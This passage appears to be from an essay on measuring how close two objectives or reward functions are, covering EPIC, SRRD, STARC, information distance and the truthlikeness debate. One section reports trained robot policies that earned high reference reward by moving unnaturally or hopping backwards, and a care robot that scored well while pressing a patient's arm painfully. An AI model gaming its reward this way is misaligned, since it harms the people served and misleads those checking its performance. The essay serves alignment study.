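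A sound distance is therefore still subject to error-regret mismatch, in which a proxy has low average error but high regret. It expresses the mismatch as a single number, U. Anyone who knew U for the real world could calculate how close an objective had to be, but U depends on which outcomes the agent can reach and may be enormous in a large world.

### Working from few samples

Real data usually include only a small fraction of the possible steps. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of start and destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) points out that when steps are missing, EPIC's averages for different states cover different sets of destinations, so shaping no longer cancels.

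In a small example with eight states, one canonical reward was computed 1,000 times, each time with a different random shaping of the same reward function. With complete data, the canonical reward never varied. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing, although the unshaped reward was only 1.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages only over steps like those in the sample. Each average leaves behind the potentials of the states it included, so SRRD adds four more averages to cancel what the first three leave. If the sample contains nearly all the ordinary forward steps, SRRD's largest possible leftover error relative to the rewards is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. This comparison favors SRRD because the researchers divide the leftover error by a quantity that grows with the number of terms in the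 formula, and SRRD has the most terms.

The experiments are better evidence. On a 20 by 20 grid and in a version of the bouncing-balls task, they compared separate samples from a reward function and a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always zero. SRRD approached zero with much less data than the other measures. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, so that even 2,000 runs covered less than 10% of the conceivable steps, EPIC did hardly better than comparing the raw rewards.

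Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a reward function, by finding the most similar functions from known agents. They tried this in seven settings, including StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four kinds of reward function in each. SRRD was more accurate than EPIC by about four percentage points on average. Its advantage was statistically significant over EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and over DARD in 24. For one kind of inferred reward in the drone combat simulation, SRRD was 78% accurate, compared with 65% for DARD and 64% for EPIC.

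This experiment measured how well the distances tell agents apart, not how well they predict regret. The researchers also left out STARC, objecting that it requires the value of a policy, which can take nearly as much computing as training an agent, and comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid that computing. The objection is fair as far as speed goes, but SRRD, like EPIC and DARD, removes shaping and not redistribution, so it still has the two-button problem.

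### Language models and reward functions, 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have applied these distances to the reward models that train chatbots. Nyanhongo and colleagues mention it only as future work. *Learning from Failures* (2025) reports a score called STARC for reward functions inferred from the behaviour of aligned language models, but there the name stands for something else, Scale and Translation Adjusted Reward Correlation. This score is the mean squared error that remains after the true scores are scaled and shifted to fit the inferred ones as closely as possible.

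This score lacks the guarantees of the original STARC. If an inferred reward function gives every reply the same score, shrinking the true scores toward zero makes the error as small as we like, so a function with no information looks perfect. Because the stretching factor must be positive, the exact opposite of the true reward does no worse than an unrelated function whose scores vary as much.

A proper distance between reward functions for chatbots would have to compare replies to the same prompt. Suppose an easy question has two replies with true scores of 9 and 8, and a hard question has two with scores of 2 and 1. A reward model swaps the scores within each pair, so it prefers the worse reply both times. The correlation over all four replies is still 0.96, and the distance is only 0.14, because both functions score replies to the easy question higher. If we subtract each question's average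 score, as STARC's canonical form would, the correlation becomes −1 and the distance becomes 1.

Work on robots and simulated agents uses EPIC more directly. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used vision-language models, which process both images and text, as reward functions. Fine-tuning reduced their EPIC distance to the true reward in every environment. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) introduces a benchmark for predicting the rewards of an agent that pursues a goal stated in words. It calculates the simple form √((1 − ρ)/2) for each trajectory (the sequence of states in one attempt) and averages the results. A predictor could therefore do well by tracking progress within each attempt, even if it couldn't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

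*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) benchmarks methods in which a language model writes a reward function as code, a program trains a simulated robot on it, and the language model revises the code based on the results. Later revisions brought smaller and smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the functions are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights rather than change the structure. They cite an analysis of EPIC distances as further evidence.

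Each task comes with a reference reward, but that reward may be a poor stand-in for what people want, so even a reward function at zero distance from it would not guarantee good behaviour. Two of the researchers rated 67 trained humanoid policies. Nine of the policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and all nine moved unnaturally. A simple script could earn a similar reward by making the robot hop while facing backwards. In a care task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

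All these measurements require the true reward or a trustworthy substitute. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends distances for cases where a dataset already contains the true rewards. Theorists can avoid this requirement by proving results that hold for every possible true reward. Skalse and Abate do this with STARC to study how much a wrong assumption about human behaviour can distort the reward function a program infers from that behaviour.

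For practical cases where the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between reward models trained by different methods or on different data. If many of the models are close together, they are more likely to be right, but methods that share a mistake would also produce similar models. For example, if every method assumed that people choose between clips only by reward, when people also care about where a clip ends, the models could all learn value instead of reward and agree almost perfectly.

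## Whether closeness depends on how values are described

When people say that an AI might share 90% of human values, they usually have no particular environment in mind. They are comparing descriptions of two value systems, and that comparison means little if the result changes when the same values are described in another language.

### The shortest program between two objectives

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a text or a picture, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (1998), in *Information Distance*, extended this idea to pairs. Their distance between x and y is the length of the shortest program that turns x into y and also turns y into x. Apart from a small correction, it equals

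max{K(x|y), K(y|x)},

where K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. K(x|y) alone would not work as a distance because it is lopsided. A very short program can turn any book into a blank page, but no short program can turn a blank page into the book.

The positive and negative prints of a black-and-white photograph differ at every point, yet they look alike to us. The information distance between them is tiny, because one short program swaps black and white in either direction. Bennett and colleagues prove that if any measure from a broad class of computable distances puts two objects close together, their information distance does too, to within a constant.

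Reversing the sign of every score turns V into −V, and −V back into V. The instruction to do this is equally short whether V takes up one line or a whole library.

A good approximation can be much further away. Suppose V is a list of random scores for a million outcomes, from 0 to 1 with three decimal places. For each score, a coin toss decides whether the approximation adds or subtracts 0.001. By the 2ε bound, maximising this approximation loses at most 0.002. But a program that turns one list into the other has to contain the results of all million coin tosses. The table gives rough distances, counting a short line of code as 100 bits.

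| Objective | What the program must contain | Distance from V, bits | Value lost by maximising it, share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −V | One instruction | 100 | 100% |
| 2V + 3 | Arithmetic in both directions | A few hundred | 0% |
| V with a worst outcome raised to the top | Its position and old score | A few hundred | 100% |
| V times a random 1,000-digit number | The number | 3,000 to 4,000 | 0% |
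| V with every score off by 0.001 | A million coin tosses | 1 million | At most 0.2% |
| An unrelated random table | The whole table | 10 million | 50% on average |

Li, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *The Similarity Metric*, proposed normalising the distance by dividing it by the complexity of the more complex object. This puts −V at about 0.00001 from V and the good approximation at 0.1, and the opposite goal looks even closer as V gets more complex. Nobody can calculate either distance exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object.

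The short distance between V and −V is meaningful because both objectives require the same knowledge of what people care about, and a small accident can turn one into the other. Program length can therefore help estimate how easily an error might happen, but not how much harm it would do.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) explains the standard result that limits this dependence. Suppose we number all the programming languages. A universal language can read a string of e zeros followed by a one, then treat whatever comes next as a program in language number e. Any program in that language therefore has a translation that is e + 1 bits longer. So the complexity of an object, meaning the length of its shortest program, differs between two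 universal languages by at most a constant, which is the same for all objects. Kolmogorov argued in 1965 that for reasonable languages this constant should be hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is almost independent of the language.

The same holds for information distance, so choosing a different language wouldn't fix the problem with −V. In a contrived language, reversing a sign might take ten million bits, but it would never take more than that, however complex V is. Random errors take many bits to describe in every language, because there are too few short programs to describe most of them. A million coin tosses have 2^1,000,000 possible results, and programs more than ten bits shorter than a million bits can describe fewer than one in a thousand of them. So for a large enough table of scores, −V is closer to V than the good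 approximation is in any universal language.

The choice of language matters much more for small differences. A few hundred bits are negligible compared with the length of *War and Peace*, but a wrong weight or a missing term may take only tens or hundreds of bits to describe. Which of two almost-right objectives is closer can then depend entirely on the language.

The constant also has no upper limit. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make a chosen object simple by adding a rule to an ordinary language so that one very short program stands for a chosen long program. If the long program describes human values without boredom, that value system becomes almost the simplest thing the new language can express, and complete human values need a longer description.

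Researchers have looked for a principled way to exclude such languages. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing how to encode programs, and suggests that a natural encoding is easier to argue for than a natural machine. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if a few basic operations, such as reversing both a planner and its reward function, add at most c bits to a description. But they require only that c feel low enough, so their definition still relies on intuition.

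In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to measure how natural a computer is without relying on intuition. Müller reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate, so if universal computers emulated one another at random, the long-run share of each would measure how natural it was. Müller proved that no stable shares exist for the set of all computers, and argued that every other attempt to remove the constants that depend on the choice of computer must fail too. Restricting the set of computers might remove some of this dependence.

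The orthogonal value that Marklund and colleagues use to define a catastrophe also depends on a language, because its definition picks out the simplest random history. They ask readers to think of Python with no imported packages. The restriction matters because a package with a one-word command for building parks would make a world full of parks easy to describe. They add that the history only needs to be very simple, not the simplest possible, so the choice between ordinary languages probably matters little to their argument.

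### Minnesotan and Arizonan weather

Philosophers of science had already met this problem when they asked how one false theory could be closer to the truth than another. If there are eight planets, "nine" seems closer than "nine billion". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) recounts, Karl Popper tried to define this closeness by comparing the true and false statements that follow from each theory. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. If you add a truth to a false theory, you also add new falsehoods, such as the combination of that truth with an old error.

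Tichý proposed counting errors about basic features instead. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A guess of cold, rainy and windy contains one error, and a guess of cold, dry and still contains three. Miller replied by describing the same weather in different terms. In his terms, weather is Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and Arizonan if it is both hot and windy or neither.

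| | Ordinary description | Errors | New description | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Hot, rainy, windy | 0 | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Guess A | Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Guess B | Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Guess C | Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The new words reverse the order, so A becomes the worst guess and C the best. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer either set of words. Someone used to the old words could call "Minnesotan" an artificial combination of two ordinary features, but someone who grew up with the new words could say the same about "rainy", which means "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

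Guess C gets everything wrong when described in ordinary words, but only one thing wrong when described in the new ones. The number of changes needed to reverse an objective also depends on how its signs are stored. Suppose one program stores separate signs for health, freedom and comfort, while another stores the sign for health and whether each of the other signs matches it. Reversing all three takes three changes in the first program but only one in the second. Programmers have good reasons to write the second kind, such as letting a single setting switch a program between minimising and maximising.

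### Natural features and relative closeness

One reply to Miller is that some features are more basic than others. On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" correspond to real divisions in nature, while "Minnesotan" doesn't, and we would learn from a mature science which features to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that we could then hardly ever estimate how close a theory is to the truth. Suppose all you know is that it is rainy. If the ordinary features are the right ones, A must be closer than B, because they differ only about rain. If the new features might be the right ones, you can't tell which is closer.

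The entry also suggests answering this by looking for evidence about which features are real, such as whether they play a part in cause and effect. This seems promising for weather, since a thermometer responds to heat whether or not it is raining. A similar approach might work for parts of human psychology. If a drug removed boredom and left every other preference alone, that would be a reason to treat boredom as a separate value. It is harder to imagine an experiment that would settle whether freedom is one value or several.

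Tichý replied that the two vocabularies describe different possibilities. The truth and guess A are neighbours in the ordinary vocabulary because they differ in only one feature, but their supposed translations into the new vocabulary differ in all three. If a possibility's neighbours are part of what it is, at least one of the translations must be wrong. But the same reasoning would also rule out translations of many scientific theories. Physicists can base classical mechanics on mass and position or on mass and momentum, and normally regard these as two ways of writing one theory.

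Raclavský's *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated. A Farewell to Miller's Argument* (2008) defends Tichý by arguing that Miller uses the new words in two incompatible ways. If we define "Minnesotan" in terms of heat and rain, we should translate it back into those terms before counting errors, and the order of the guesses never reverses. If it is a basic concept, we have no rule for translating it, so the two counts are about different guesses. Raclavský holds that closeness always depends on a system of concepts as well as on the guess and the truth.

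In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Miller and Taliga answer with an example from mathematics. The theory of ordering can start from "less than" or from "less than or equal to", and everybody accepts that the two versions are interchangeable. A concept can therefore be basic in one version of a theory and derived in another.

Taliga had also objected that closeness is no longer objective if it depends on a choice of concepts. Raclavský replies that a function with an extra input is as objective as any other, and compares the choice of concepts to a choice of units. Raclavský's position is consistent, but the comparison is weak. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two lengths is greater, whereas switching between the two vocabularies changes which guess is closer.

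We could instead judge closeness relative to an interest, meaning what someone wants to use the guess for. A walker who believes guess A takes a coat and an umbrella, and ends up too warm but dry. A walker who believes guess C takes only the coat and gets soaked. A is the better guess for both of them, whichever words they use to describe the weather. But someone who has bet on whether the weather will be Minnesotan would do better to believe C. Judging by interests removes the dependence on vocabulary but gives no general answer to which guess is closer. That is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to show that science is approaching the truth. It matters less when comparing objectives, because the true objective already supplies the interest, and regret measures how badly the proxy serves it.

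### What counts as one term

Miller's argument also applies to lists of values. In the budget example, an objective that leaves out freedom includes two of the three good things. If we divide freedom into freedom of speech, movement and religion, the same objective includes only two of five. Its score falls from 67% to 40%, although nothing about the objective or its results has changed.

Redescribing the features can also change what kind of mistake an objective contains. Suppose a council has a budget of 10 to divide between parks and libraries, and the true objective is x + 2y, where x is spending on parks and y is spending on libraries. Another official describes the same plans by total spending, t = x + y, and by how much more libraries get than parks, l = y − x. In those terms, the true objective is 1.5t + 0.5l.

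| Proxy | Mistake in terms of parks and libraries | Mistake in terms of total and lead | True value after maximising |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y, or t | Wrong weights | Lead left out | Anywhere from 10 to 20 |
| x, or 0.5t − 0.5l | Libraries left out | Wrong sign on the lead | 10 |
| y − x, or l | Wrong sign on parks | Total left out | 20 |

Whether an error counts as a missing term, a wrong weight or a wrong sign therefore depends on how the values are listed. MIRI's retelling of Yudkowsky's boredom example likewise changed the error from a missing term to a wrong weight.

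Theorems about such errors depend on the list as well. Cross and colleagues' limit for tradeoff proxies, the worst point on the frontier, assumes a fixed list of features. With parks and libraries as the features, every way of spending the full budget is on the frontier, and the worst is to spend it all on parks, which gives half the best possible value. If the features are instead total and lead, the only plan on the frontier is to spend everything on libraries, which gives both the highest total and the largest lead. Any proxy that increases with both features then achieves the full value of 20.

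The second guarantee is stronger because the second list contains more information. An agent that values the lead must prefer libraries to parks for a given total, and the official who wrote that list had already worked out which mattered more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof about omitted features also depends on the list, because it assumes that every feature uses up resources. Parks and libraries do, but a lead doesn't, so the theorem covers only the first list.

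### Fixing the environment

Comparing how two objectives rank policies seems to avoid this dependence on description. In a fixed environment, two objectives that rank all policies alike are equivalent, however they are written. For example, spending everything on libraries beats spending everything on parks by 20 to 10, whether we write the true objective as x + 2y or as 1.5t + 0.5l. Similarly, trained networks can compute the same function with very different weights.

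But distances such as STARC can still depend on how finely someone describes the environment. At the railway junction with four settings, the distance between people's scores and the faulty agent's was 0.75. Suppose the agent can also choose one of 100 messages for a display board, which goes blank if the trains crash. Nobody cares about the messages, so each safe setting now has 100 versions with the same score, making 300 safe outcomes and one crash. With every outcome weighted equally, the correlation rises from −0.13 to 0.96 and the distance falls to 0.14, although the agent still crashes the trains. Regret as a share of the range is 100% in both descriptions, because it depends only on the outcome the agent chooses and the best and worst outcomes available.

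Regret therefore passes both tests, but it depends on what the environment allows. In the budget example, the regret from maximising reported comfort is 17% of the range if persuasion is possible and zero if it isn't. Likewise, an objective with the wrong sign on pain is disastrous if the agent can cause pain but harmless if it can't.

Requiring two objectives to be close in every environment would be too strict. Unless one of them scores everything alike, two objectives that differ by more than scale and a constant shift must rank some pair of gambles in opposite orders. In an environment that offers only those two gambles, an agent that maximises the proxy gets the worse one, so the regret is 100% of the range. The worst-case distance would therefore be zero for equivalent objectives and the maximum for all others, and doubling comfort's weight would count as just as wrong as −V.

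Averaging over environments would avoid this, but we would have to decide how much weight to give each one. If we gave simpler environments more weight, the result would again depend on a programming language, because the measure of simplicity does. If we instead weighted environments by how likely an AI is to encounter them, evidence could partly settle the weights, since engineers can investigate where they will use a system and what it can do there.

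Observing people's choices in one environment doesn't settle what they would want in another. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even if people are perfectly rational, removing part of the uncertainty about their reward function can require seeing their best behaviour in environments that together cover every way the world might respond. Estimates of the distance between two objectives also go out of date when an AI gains new abilities, such as persuasion, even if neither objective changes.
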